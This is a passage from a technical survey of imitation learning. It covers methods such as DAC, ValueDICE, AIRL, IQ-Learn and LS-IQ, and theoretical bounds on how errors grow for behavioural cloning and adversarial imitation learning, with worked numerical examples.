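Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) deals with the bias by also assigning rewards after an episode ends. The agent then moves to an extra absorbing state, where it stays. DAC adds this state to both the demonstrations and the learner's episodes, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state.

In the example with the detour, suppose we count 100 steps, of which the expert spends 98 in the absorbing state. After retraining, the discriminator gives that state a reward of about 0.7 per step. The detour delays arrival by two steps, which loses about 1.4 in reward, and the extra move from state 1 to state 2 adds only 0.4, so the detour now lowers the total reward.

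Kostrikov and colleagues also studied the problem on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, whereas DAC learned the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the fix takes some work to implement because it needs a wrapper around the environment to add the absorbing state.

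DAC's other change reduces the number of episodes needed for training. GAIL discards its recordings after each round because they come from an outdated policy. DAC keeps them in a replay buffer and trains the discriminator and the policy on them repeatedly, using a reinforcement-learning method that can learn from old data. Kostrikov and colleagues report that this cut the required interaction with the environment by a factor of about ten on average.

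The discriminator now compares the expert with all past policies together, not with the current one. If the expert and the current learner both spend 0.3 of their steps on a state-action pair, but the average in the buffer is 0.1, the discriminator gives D = 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5. The learner then keeps moving towards a pair it already visits often enough. In principle, DAC could correct this by weighting old pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them, but these weights are hard to estimate and can make training unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found the algorithm worked well anyway.

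As with the running-average rule in the previous section, a buffer that matches the expert suggests that the past policies match the expert on average, but the latest policy may not.

### ValueDICE: removing the learner's samples

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, rewrite the objective so that it no longer needs samples from the current policy. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises KL(d^π ‖ d^E) instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The starting point is a known identity:

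−KL(d^π ‖ d^E) = min_x { log E_expert[e^(x(s,a))] − E_learner[x(s, a)] }.

Here E_expert and E_learner are averages over the pairs that each agent visits, and the minimum is over all functions x. Up to a constant, the best x is log(d^π/d^E), which is the negative of the reward log D − log(1 − D). If a pair makes up 0.1 of the learner's visits and 0.3 of the expert's, log(d^π/d^E) is −1.10.

The average over the learner's pairs is the term that requires new episodes. ValueDICE removes it by writing x as a difference,

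x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · (average of ν(s′, a′) over the next state and action),

where ν is a new function to learn, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. When we add up x along an episode with these weights, ν at each step appears once with a plus sign and once, from the step before, with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the first step. The problem becomes

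max_π min_ν { log E_expert[e^(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1 − γ) · E_first[ν(s₁, a₁)] },

where the inner ν(s′, a′) stands for the same average as before, and E_first is an average over first states. The actions a₁ and a′ come from the current policy, which the computer can sample without running the environment.

So the formula needs only the expert's transitions and some first states, like BC, yet it still compares occupancies. Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE on states arranged in a ring, with demonstrations covering only three of them. It learned to return to the demonstrated states from anywhere on the ring, which BC cannot learn from those demonstrations. In their larger experiments, they mixed in a small amount of replay data, because demonstrations contain little information about what happens outside the demonstrated states. They added this data to both sides of the comparison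 so the expert's policy remains the correct answer.

ValueDICE is still a game between two networks. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, warn that the policy's step size may need careful tuning. The logarithm outside the expert average also biases gradients estimated from small random batches of data, although this bias made little difference in the original experiments.

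### AIRL: rewards that survive a change of environment

When GAIL has matched the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so its reward is no use for training a new policy if the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called AIRL. They give the discriminator a special form,

D(s, a) = e^(f(s,a)) / (e^(f(s,a)) + π(a | s)).

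The learner's own action probability π(a | s) is already available, so training only has to find f. A little algebra gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so using this as the reward means maximising f with an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5, f equals log π^E(a | s). In the one-state example, f is −0.36 for action 1 and −1.20 for action 2. The difference is about 0.85, the same as in the previous section's entropy-regularised game, so f still reflects the expert's preference for action 1 even though D no longer does.

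However, log π^E only describes what the expert does in the original environment. If the expert walks round the left side of a wall, f favours turning left, including after someone has blocked that route. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of reward shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on the route, while g depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues show that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the connections between states meet a further condition.

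One test of whether learned rewards transfer used a maze where the route to the goal led round the left of a wall in training and round the right afterwards. Only new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Another test disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the old GAIL policy. AIRL's reward clearly transferred, although a lot of performance was lost.

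Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL for plain imitation in an unchanged environment. The state-only restriction can hurt performance in this setting, and on one running task it roughly halved the score. AIRL is therefore mainly worth considering when someone wants to reuse the reward.

### IQ-Learn: one function for both players

AIRL still trains a reward and a policy separately. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace both with a soft Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s, including the entropy bonuses from later steps. With the bonus coefficient set to 1, Q determines everything else:

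- the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ_a e^(Q(s,a));
- the best policy is π(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s));
- the reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V(s′) over next states).

For example, suppose Q(s, a) = 2 and the action always leads to a state whose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0. The value of that state is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31. With γ = 0.99, the reward for the first action must be 2 − 1.30 = 0.70. In the next state, the policy takes the better action with probability 0.73.

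Since the policy player's best reply is available from a formula, only one maximisation remains:

max_Q { E_expert[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) · E_first[V(s₁)] },

where r is the reward that Q implies, and φ(r) is r minus a penalty. The expert average pushes up the rewards along the demonstrations. The other term pushes down the value that the best policy for those rewards could achieve from the start. Garg and colleagues show that the whole expression is concave in Q. A table of Q-values therefore has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, and there is no alternation between players. A neural network loses the concavity, as usual, but training still avoids the back-and-forth between reward and policy.

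The limits on the reward and the choice of φ determine which distance the method minimises. A squared penalty gives the χ² divergence, which Garg and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

The simplification is less complete when actions are continuous, such as a robot's motor torques, because the sum in V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to calculate. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network to approximate the formula, so there are two networks again, although the policy update only has to follow Q. IQ-Learn can train on demonstrations alone or with new episodes, and Garg and colleagues report needing substantially fewer episodes than earlier methods. But the recovered reward depends on the environment's transitions, so it does not transfer the way AIRL's reward can.

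### LS-IQ: keeping the reward bounded

IQ-Learn's derivation applies the squared penalty only to the expert's pairs. If c is the size of the penalty, the best reward is (d^E − d^π)/(2c · d^E), which becomes enormous when the expert rarely visits a pair. With c = 1 and shares of 0.001 for the expert and 0.1 for the learner, it is −49.5. Garg and colleagues' code for continuous control avoids this by penalising the learner's pairs too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, work out what that change does. With equal weight on both sides, the best reward becomes

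r* = (1/c) · (d^E − d^π)/(d^E + d^π).

The reward r* always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = 1, the rare pair now gets −0.98, and the pair with shares of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.5. For this c, r* equals 2D* − 1, where D* is GAIL's best discriminator.

With c = 1, the same method can be seen more simply as fitting Q by least squares so that the implied reward is close to +1 on the expert's pairs and −1 on the learner's. Where both visit the same pair, the fit is a weighted average of the two targets. With weights of 0.3 for the expert and 0.1 for the learner, it is (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1))/0.4 = 0.5.

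These fixed targets help LS-IQ handle the end of an episode. IQ-Learn gives an ended episode a value of zero, so it has a bias similar to GAIL's. LS-IQ assumes that the absorbing state keeps giving a reward of +1 per step in demonstrations and −1 per step in the learner's episodes. With γ = 0.99, the absorbing state is therefore worth +100 or −100. In a test where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, LS-IQ reached the goal consistently and IQ-Learn did not.

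Some of LS-IQ's improvement comes from a step that the theory does not fully justify. The method sets the target for all the expert's Q-values to the maximum, here 100, instead of calculating it from the next state. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the method towards the expert's data and that they can justify it only intuitively, but it improved performance significantly. The penalty itself has since gained stronger support, because the fast convergence result by Zhou and colleagues uses the same kind of squared penalty on both agents' state-action pairs.

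### Latent Wasserstein AIL: a better measure of distance

When the learner and the expert have no state-action pairs in common, GAIL's divergence stays at 1.39 however far the learner is from the expert. The Wasserstein distance changes with how far apart they are, but it depends on how distance between states is measured, and the usual straight-line distance can be misleading. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line even if the route between them is long.

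Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learn the distance before imitation starts. They collect a small amount of data from random behaviour, about 1% of what the learner later gathers. From these recordings they train a model to predict which states an agent is likely to visit from a given starting state, depending on the goal it is pursuing. The model represents each state s as a list of numbers φ(s), and states with similar futures should get similar lists. Yang and colleagues then freeze φ and solve

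min_π max_f { E_learner[f(φ(s), φ(s′))] − E_expert[f(φ(s), φ(s′))] },

where f cannot change faster than a set rate as its inputs change. The best f is high on moves that the learner makes too often, so the reward has to use −f. The algorithm puts it through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1.

This objective uses only states, so the demonstrations do not need to include actions. BC would first have to estimate the missing actions. Yang and colleagues report expert-level results on several simulated robots from a single demonstration without actions. The learner still needs many episodes of its own, and the random data adds slightly to that total. The reward, like −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it can again favour long episodes unless the implementation treats their endings separately.

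## Theory: how errors grow with the length of the task

The classical theoretical argument for AIL is that it loses less reward than behavioural cloning on long tasks. In a task of H steps, a small error at each step can reduce a cloned policy's total reward by an amount proportional to H², while an adversarially trained policy's loss is proportional to H. Both bounds are correct, but they use different measures of error.

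### Where H² and H come from

Take a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that at each step, in states drawn from the expert's own visits, the clone chooses a wrong action with probability at most ε. The clone behaves exactly like the expert until its first mistake, so that mistake comes at step h with probability at most ε. In the worst case the clone earns nothing from then on and loses H − h + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

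imitation gap ≤ ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2.

AIL limits the difference in occupancies instead. If the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancies is at most ε at every step, the learner loses at most ε in reward per step, so

imitation gap ≤ H · ε.

Early mistakes need no separate treatment here, because their consequences already appear in the later occupancies.

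Consider a task with 1,000 steps in which each right action earns 1 and a single wrong action ends all further reward. A clone that errs with probability 0.0001 per step still earns its reward at step h with probability 0.9999^h. It collects about 952 in total, so it loses about 48. A learner whose occupancy mismatch is 0.0001 at every step loses at most 0.1 in total.

The two ε's are different quantities, so this does not mean that AIL is 500 times better. The clone's occupancy mismatch is 0.0001 at step 1 but about 0.095 at step 1,000, since nearly a tenth of its episodes have failed by then. To keep the mismatch below 0.0001 until the end, any learner must err with a probability of at most about one in ten million per step. A clone that accurate would lose about 0.05.

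Small occupancy mismatch is in general a stronger condition than small action error. A mismatch of ε implies an action error of at most 2ε on the expert's states, but with an action error of ε, the mismatch can grow to hε by step h. Neither bound specifies how much data or training a learner needs to reach its ε.

### The same contrast in two other forms

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a similar result for discounted rewards in episodes that never end. The sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), replaces the horizon. The clone's gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the average KL divergence between the expert's and the clone's action probabilities. For GAIL, the gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). Here ε is instead GAIL's divergence between occupancies.

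Their worst case for cloning has three states. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of +1 forever, and the other leads to a state that gives −1 forever. With γ = 0.99, the starting state accounts for only 1% of the discounted visits. A clone that errs there 1% of the time therefore has an average error of just 0.0001, because it can make the mistake only once. But the mistake affects every later reward, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.01 × 99 ≈ 2, or about 2 × 0.0001 × 100².

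The comparison is less clear with finite data. For a deterministic expert, the cloning bound shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs, but the GAIL bound shrinks only as 1/√m. Ignoring constants and the sizes of the classes, the bounds for an effective horizon of 100 are 10,000/m for cloning and 100/√m for GAIL, so cloning has the better bound once m exceeds 10,000. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not make GAIL better overall.

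Swamy and colleagues explain the extra factor of H by writing the imitation gap as a sum over the expert's states:

V_r(π^E) − V_r(π) = Σ_h E_expert[ Q_h(s, a) − (average of Q_h(s, a′) over the learner's actions a′) ].

Here Q_h(s, a) is the total reward from step h onwards after taking action a in state s and then following the learner's policy. An adversary that compares occupancies only needs functions as large as a single reward. An adversary that compares actions on the expert's states needs functions like Q, which can be H times larger because one action can affect all later rewards. Solving the occupancy game to an accuracy of ε per step therefore gives a gap of order Hε, while solving the action game to the same accuracy gives a gap of order H²ε. Swamy and colleagues also construct examples that reach both rates.

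Some researchers group ValueDICE with behavioural cloning, so when it trains on demonstrations alone, its worst-case error also grows with the square of the task length (H²).

A learner that can query the expert, as in DAgger, has a bound of order μHε. The recoverability μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover in one step, μ is about 1 and the bound grows only linearly with H. In the task where one mistake ends all reward, μ is about H, so querying the expert does not help much. For such tasks, Swamy and colleagues prove that an action error of κ in each state can reduce total reward by order κH², whatever the training method. Matching occupancies then requires an action error of about κ/H, which can be hard to achieve in practice.

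### Counting failed episodes instead of wrong actions

The bounds so far take ε as given. Foster and colleagues ask how small the error becomes after N demonstrations, and measure it by the probability ρ that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and B, the imitation gap is at most B·ρ, since an episode without a departure adds nothing to the gap.

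To relate ρ to N for a deterministic expert, suppose the policy class contains M deterministic policies, including the expert's, and cloning picks one that agrees with every demonstration.

1. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction ρ of episodes agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN).
2. The probability that any of the M candidates with an error of ρ or more survives is at most M·e^(−ρN).
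3. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives ρ = log(M/δ)/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most B · log(M/δ)/N. With M = 1,000 candidates, N = 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, ρ is at most 0.0099, so the clone loses at most about 10 in the 1,000-step task. Putting 0.0099 into the classical H² formula gives a bound of nearly 5,000, even though the maximum possible loss is 1,000.

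This is consistent with the earlier bounds. A clone's average error per step can be up to H times smaller than ρ, so the classical argument includes a factor of H when it converts that error into ρ. The conversion is unnecessary because the demonstrations limit ρ directly.

The short proof needs a perfect fit to the data, which training rarely achieves. Foster and colleagues' main result covers cloning with the logarithmic loss. They measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions,

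D²(π) = Σ_τ ( √Pr_π(τ) − √Pr_expert(τ) )².

With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning brings D² below 2 log(M/δ)/N. For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most 4B·D², which leads to the final bound of 8B · log(2M/δ)/N. If the optimiser stops slightly short of the best logarithmic loss, the gap grows by B times the shortfall. If the loss counts wrong actions instead, the gap can grow by BH times the shortfall.

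### Stochastic experts

A stochastic expert is harder to copy than a deterministic one. Suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7 at the first step, and this choice decides whether every later step gives a reward of 1 or 0. The observed frequency in N demonstrations typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.46/√N, so the clone's value is off by about 0.46·H/√N. With H = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the error is about 4.6. If the expert always took the same action at that step, one demonstration would be enough to learn it.

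Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts is, up to constants,

√(σ² · log(M/δ)/N) + B · log N · log(M/δ)/N.

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its later reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most B² for any expert. If each choice changes the expected later reward by at most a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to H.

In the worst case, the gap is of order B/√N instead of B/N. When total reward can be as large as H, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the gap below a fixed target is proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that even a learner that can query the expert cannot avoid this.

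### How the horizon can hide in the policy class

H does not appear in these formulas, but B and M may depend on it. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies that use the same rule at every step, and log M is about 14. If the rule can differ at each of 1,000 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies, and log M is about 14,000.

The table gives the order of the gap in each case, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If each step has its own rule, chosen from m candidates, then log M = H log m.

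| Total reward | Rule | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | Shared by all steps | (log M)/N | √((log M)/N) |
| At most H | Shared by all steps | H(log M)/N | H√((log M)/N) |
| At most 1 | Separate for each step | H(log m)/N | √(H(log m)/N) |
| At most H | Separate for each step | H²(log m)/N | H√(H(log m)/N) |

The classical H² scaling therefore applies again for a deterministic expert when every step has its own rule. Much of the theory for small, finite problems assumes this setting. In practice, people usually train one network for all steps, which is closer to the cases in the first two rows.

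Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot for 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game Beamrider for 50 to 300 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every length. The gap between the clone and the expert did not grow with length, and on Beamrider it shrank slightly. The gap did grow in a third task, where a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. This is probably because longer sequences need a more complex expert. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also increased with length.

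### What access to the expert or the environment can add

For policies that use the same rule at every time step, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than H/N on every problem. Their lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert, can recover easily from mistakes and knows the environment's transition probabilities, so it also applies to AIL.

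For example, suppose each episode lasts H steps, one episode in N starts in a rare state, and the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. After N demonstrations, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the rare state. It then has to guess the right action there, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the loss at every step. The expected loss is of order H/N. Neither a simulator nor expert queries in N ordinary episodes can help, because actions do not affect which state comes up.

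Access can still help a lot on particular problems. When each step has its own rule, expert queries reduce the bound for deterministic experts from H(log M)/N to about μ(log M)/N. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with a state that reveals which policy the expert is following. The expert never visits this state, so it is missing from the demonstrations, but a learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert's policy after a few episodes. In another task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second step offers an easy way to correct any mistake. They acknowledge that these examples are somewhat contrived.

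These results about querying the expert do not rule out a benefit from acting in the environment without queries, as AIL does. Foster and colleagues cite separate work that proves a better dependence on the horizon in that setting.

### When no available policy matches the expert

The reply to the classical argument assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy. This assumption may fail when a small network imitates a larger one, or when a robot cannot see everything its operator saw.

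Cloning can then choose badly even with unlimited data. Take an expert that always acts deterministically for 100 steps, and two candidate policies:

- Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 99.9% of episodes. In the remaining 0.1%, which start in an unusual state, it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1/10.
- Policy B takes a wrong first action in 18% of all episodes and is otherwise perfect.

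The average logarithmic loss per episode is 0.001 × 100 × log 10 ≈ 0.23 for A and −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 for B, so cloning selects B. But if one mistake ends all reward, B fails 180 times as often as A. An adversarial learner with a rich enough reward class would select A, because A's occupancies are much closer to the expert's.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, work out how large this effect can be. Let D²_min be the smallest squared Hellinger distance from the expert that any policy in the class achieves. Suppose also that the expert never gives an action more than W times the probability that a policy in the class gives it. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's D² is at most a constant times

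log(M/δ)/N + log W · log(1/δ)/N + (H · log W/δ) · D²_min.

More demonstrations shrink the first two terms but not the third. The factor H log W in the third term is necessary even with unlimited data, and cloning can fail completely if W has no limit. If total reward is at most 1, the imitation gap is at most √D², so multiplying D² by H can multiply the gap by √H.

Changing the loss at each step does not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an H-step problem and a policy class with a separate rule for each step. For every learner that chooses these rules in order, using only its earlier choices and the expert's behaviour up to the current step, there is an expert for which the expected D² is at least of order H · D²_min. In this construction, however, D²_min is 2^(−H), or about one in a million for 20 steps, so it is unclear how much the theorem matters in practice.

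One method avoids the factor of H, and it happens to be a game. For each demonstration, let x be the product of a policy's action probabilities divided by the same product for a rival policy. The method, called a ρ-estimator, chooses the policy that minimises the total of

(1 − √x)/(1 + √x)

against the worst rival in the class. Cloning corresponds to using −log x in place of this function. The new function never exceeds 1, so a few demonstrations that a policy finds very improbable cannot dominate the result, as they did for policy A. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most a constant times log(M/δ)/N + D²_min.

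This game needs only the demonstrations, so in principle a learner can avoid the factor of H without any contact with the environment, but the computation is difficult. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple next-token models with two tokens and d fixed features. They show that if learning parities from noisy examples, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as experts believe, then for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor as small as e^((log max(d, H))^(1−c)), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of H. The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √H, and they give a polynomial-time method that reduces the factor from H to H/K for any constant K.

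The hardness result also applies to adversarial training of such models, because their dynamics are already known and running the learner reveals nothing new.

### When actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' argument for deterministic experts counts an episode as a failure if any action differs from the expert's. This works for moves in a game or words in a sentence, but a robot's motor command is a real number. A learned command will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so ρ is 1 however close the two are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with smooth functions on an interval, where a learner given N exact examples can bring the average error down to 1/N and still be wrong at essentially every new point.

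They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially. Their first theorem concerns "simple" policies, which depend only on the current state, have a smooth average action, and add the same kind of randomness in every state. For any whole numbers k ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2, let ε_N = N^(−s/k). There is a family of control problems with k + 2 dimensions, smooth deterministic experts and one fixed cost function, such that for every N ≥ 1 and H ≥ 2:

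- some algorithm that returns simple policies keeps the expected action error on the expert's states, added up over the episode, below C₁ · ε_N on every problem in the family;
- every algorithm that returns simple policies has, on some problem in the family, an expected imitation gap of at least C₂ · min(1.05^H · ε_N, 1/(ML²)).

In this theorem, L limits how fast the policy's average action can change, and M limits how fast the slope of that average can change. C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s. When H is 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000.

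What makes the result surprising is that the systems are stable. The effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The trouble comes from the learner's own corrections. A simplified version has one number x as its state, which changes according to

x′ = ±1.2 · x + u,

where u is the action and the sign is unknown. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves like u = kx, so each step multiplies an error by k + 1.2 or k − 1.2. No value of k makes both smaller than 1 in size. If k is 0, an error of one in a million grows to about 0.009 in 50 steps, and any other k makes things worse for one of the signs. This simplified system is unstable without control, but Simchowitz and colleagues build a stable version in two dimensions, where the demonstrations never show which correction is the right one.

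Another theorem drops the restriction to simple policies. If the system may be unstable without control, every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations has a gap of at least C₂ · min(2^H · ε_N, 1) on at least one problem. The theorem holds for horizons between 2 and ½e^(d/8), where d is the dimension of the state, so a horizon of 100 steps requires a state with at least 43 dimensions.

These results also cover inverse reinforcement learning without interaction, so an adversarial loss alone does not protect the learner. They depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, although finding one might take a lot of computation. In the simplified example, a single trial reveals the sign. AIL's trial runs provide this kind of information, which is a stronger argument for it than the original H² bound. But Simchowitz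 and colleagues do not prove that AIL uses this information well, and they leave the benefits and limits of interaction as an open question.

Better demonstrations can also solve the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly enough over a region, plain cloning with smooth policies has a gap of at most a multiple of H times the total action error, plus a small term for the edges of the region. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording can keep the error from growing exponentially, without querying the expert again.

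For systems that are stable without control, Zhang and colleagues show that action chunking is enough. The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between, which gives errors time to die away before the next correction. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a delayed policy, which acts at every step but on an older state, reduces the compounding of errors just as much. For smooth deterministic dynamics, the paper proves that errors over H steps with chunks of k actions can still grow at least as fast as (k + 1)^(H/k). With k = 8 and H = 40, that is about 59,000, compared with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, in the worst case for ordinary cloning.

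Exponential growth in error is a worst case, and ordinary benchmarks may not show it. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a walking robot, plain behavioural cloning did no worse over 500 steps than over 50, even though the robot's actions are continuous.

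## Theory: how many demonstrations are needed in small, finite problems

When a problem has few enough states to list in a table, theorists can work out quite precisely how many demonstrations each method needs. No neural network has to generalise from similar states, and a computer can solve the optimisation exactly, so the remaining error comes from having too little data. The results below assume that each step has its own rule and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all but one also assume a deterministic expert. |S| denotes the number of states. Whether cloning or AIL needs fewer demonstrations depends mainly on what happens after a wrong action.

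### Cloning and the states it has not seen

With a deterministic expert, a clone is always right in a state that the demonstrations visited at the same step, so it can only go wrong in the other states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this to bound the clone's average gap:

1. Suppose the expert is in state s at step h with probability p. All N demonstrations miss s at that step with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the expert is in s and the data do not cover it is p(1 − p)^N. This is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 0.37/N. A common state is almost certain to be in the data, and a very rare one hardly matters.
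2. Adding this up over all states, the expert is in an unseen state with probability at most about 0.37|S|/N at each step.
3. In the worst case, the classical argument in the previous section multiplies this error per step by H(H + 1)/2.

The gap is at most of order |S|H²/N. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, this expression equals 20, out of a largest possible gap of 100. Including the constants lowers the bound to about 4.

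No other method that learns only from demonstrations can do much better than behavioural cloning in the worst case. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues use a problem like the toy case with X, Y and the trap, but with more good states. One good state is common, and each of the others has probability 1/(N + 1), the value that maximises the clone's bound. The expert's action earns 1 and leads to a new good state drawn with the same probabilities, and any other action leads to the trap. The demonstrations give no information about the right action in a state that doesn't appear in them, so every learner has to guess there. The learner's average gap is therefore of order |S|H²/N, capped at the maximum of H.

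The same limit applies to a learner that can query the expert during N episodes of its own, as in DAgger. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it enters the trap, where it can learn nothing more. It does best by following the expert throughout, which gives it N ordinary demonstrations. This agrees with the bound for expert queries in the previous section, because one mistake here can reduce the total reward by about H even if the expert takes over afterwards.

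Learning from rewards is harder than learning from demonstrations in the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares imitation learning with reinforcement learning, where the learner sees the reward but has no expert. The worst-case gap for reinforcement learning after N episodes is of order √(H³|S||A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions. For the 20-state problem with two actions and 10,000 episodes, that comes to 63, compared with 20 for imitation from 10,000 demonstrations.

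### Stochastic experts and average gaps

Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) also show that when the expert is stochastic, cloning by counting has an average gap of at most order |S|H²(log N)/N. This seems to contradict the previous section, where a stochastic expert slowed the worst-case rate from 1/N to 1/√N.

The two results differ because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues note in a comparison of published guarantees that the result for counting concerns the expected gap, while the others hold with high probability. Suppose again that the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7 and that this choice decides all later reward. The observed frequency may be 0.72 in one set of demonstrations and 0.68 in another. The clone does slightly better than the expert in one case and slightly worse in the other. These differences cancel when we average over many sets of demonstrations,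 but someone who has only one set still faces an error of order 1/√N.

### When the states do not connect

Now suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate the occupancies of any policy. The simplest form of AIL, called total-variation AIL and used earlier for the toy case, picks the policy whose occupancies are closest to the shares of demonstrations in each state-action pair.

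With N demonstrations, the shares typically differ from the expert's true occupancies by a total of order √(|S|/N) at each step. Summed over the H steps of an episode, the error is of order H√(|S|/N), and the imitation gap is at most twice this error, for the same reason as in the no-regret inequality. This bound grows only linearly with H, but halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for the cloning bound.

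A small example shows that total-variation AIL really can lose this much. An episode has one step and starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The expert always takes the right action, which earns 1. Of ten demonstrations, four happen to start in state 1 and six in state 2, so the targets for the right action are 0.4 and 0.6. Let β be the probability that the learner takes the right action in state 1. The mismatch in that state is

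|0.4 − 0.5β| + 0.5(1 − β).

The mismatch falls as β rises to 0.8 and then stays at 0.1, so a learner that acts wrongly in state 1 a fifth of the time matches the data exactly as well as the expert does. Any learner visits state 1 more often than the demonstrations do, and the extra visits add the same amount to the mismatch whether the learner acts rightly or wrongly. A learner that settles on β = 0.8 loses 0.1, while a behavioural clone makes no mistakes because it has seen both states.

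We can make this problem longer by keeping the agent in its starting state for the whole episode. The imbalance between the two states is then the same at every step, so the possible loss is 0.1H. With 20 equally likely states, 100 steps and 100 demonstrations, total-variation AIL loses about 17 on average if it picks the worst of the policies that match the data equally well, and about half that if it picks one at random. With two actions, cloning loses about 0.3, because it guesses only when an episode starts in a state that appears in none of the 100 demonstrations.

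Part of the trouble is specific to total variation. In the one-step example, GAIL's divergence is 0.010 if the learner takes the right action in both states, and 0.074 if β is 0.8. Solving GAIL's problem exactly would therefore avoid the mistake. However, simulations suggest that GAIL's gap may also grow with the horizon when states do not connect.

### MIMIC-MD: copy what the data cover and match the rest

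Total-variation AIL can ignore the expert's action in a demonstrated state, while behavioural cloning cannot use the transition probabilities even when they are supplied.

Rajaraman and colleagues combine the two methods in an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. It works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action in every state that the first half visits at the same step.
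3. Call an episode covered for as long as it passes only through these states. The learner and the expert act identically in covered episodes, so there is nothing to match.
4. Use the second half to estimate how often the expert is in each state-action pair after leaving the covered states.
5. Choose the actions in the remaining states so that the learner's own frequencies after leaving are as close as possible to these estimates.

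The second half is necessary because a demonstration from the first half never leaves the covered states, so it contains no information about what the expert does after leaving those states.

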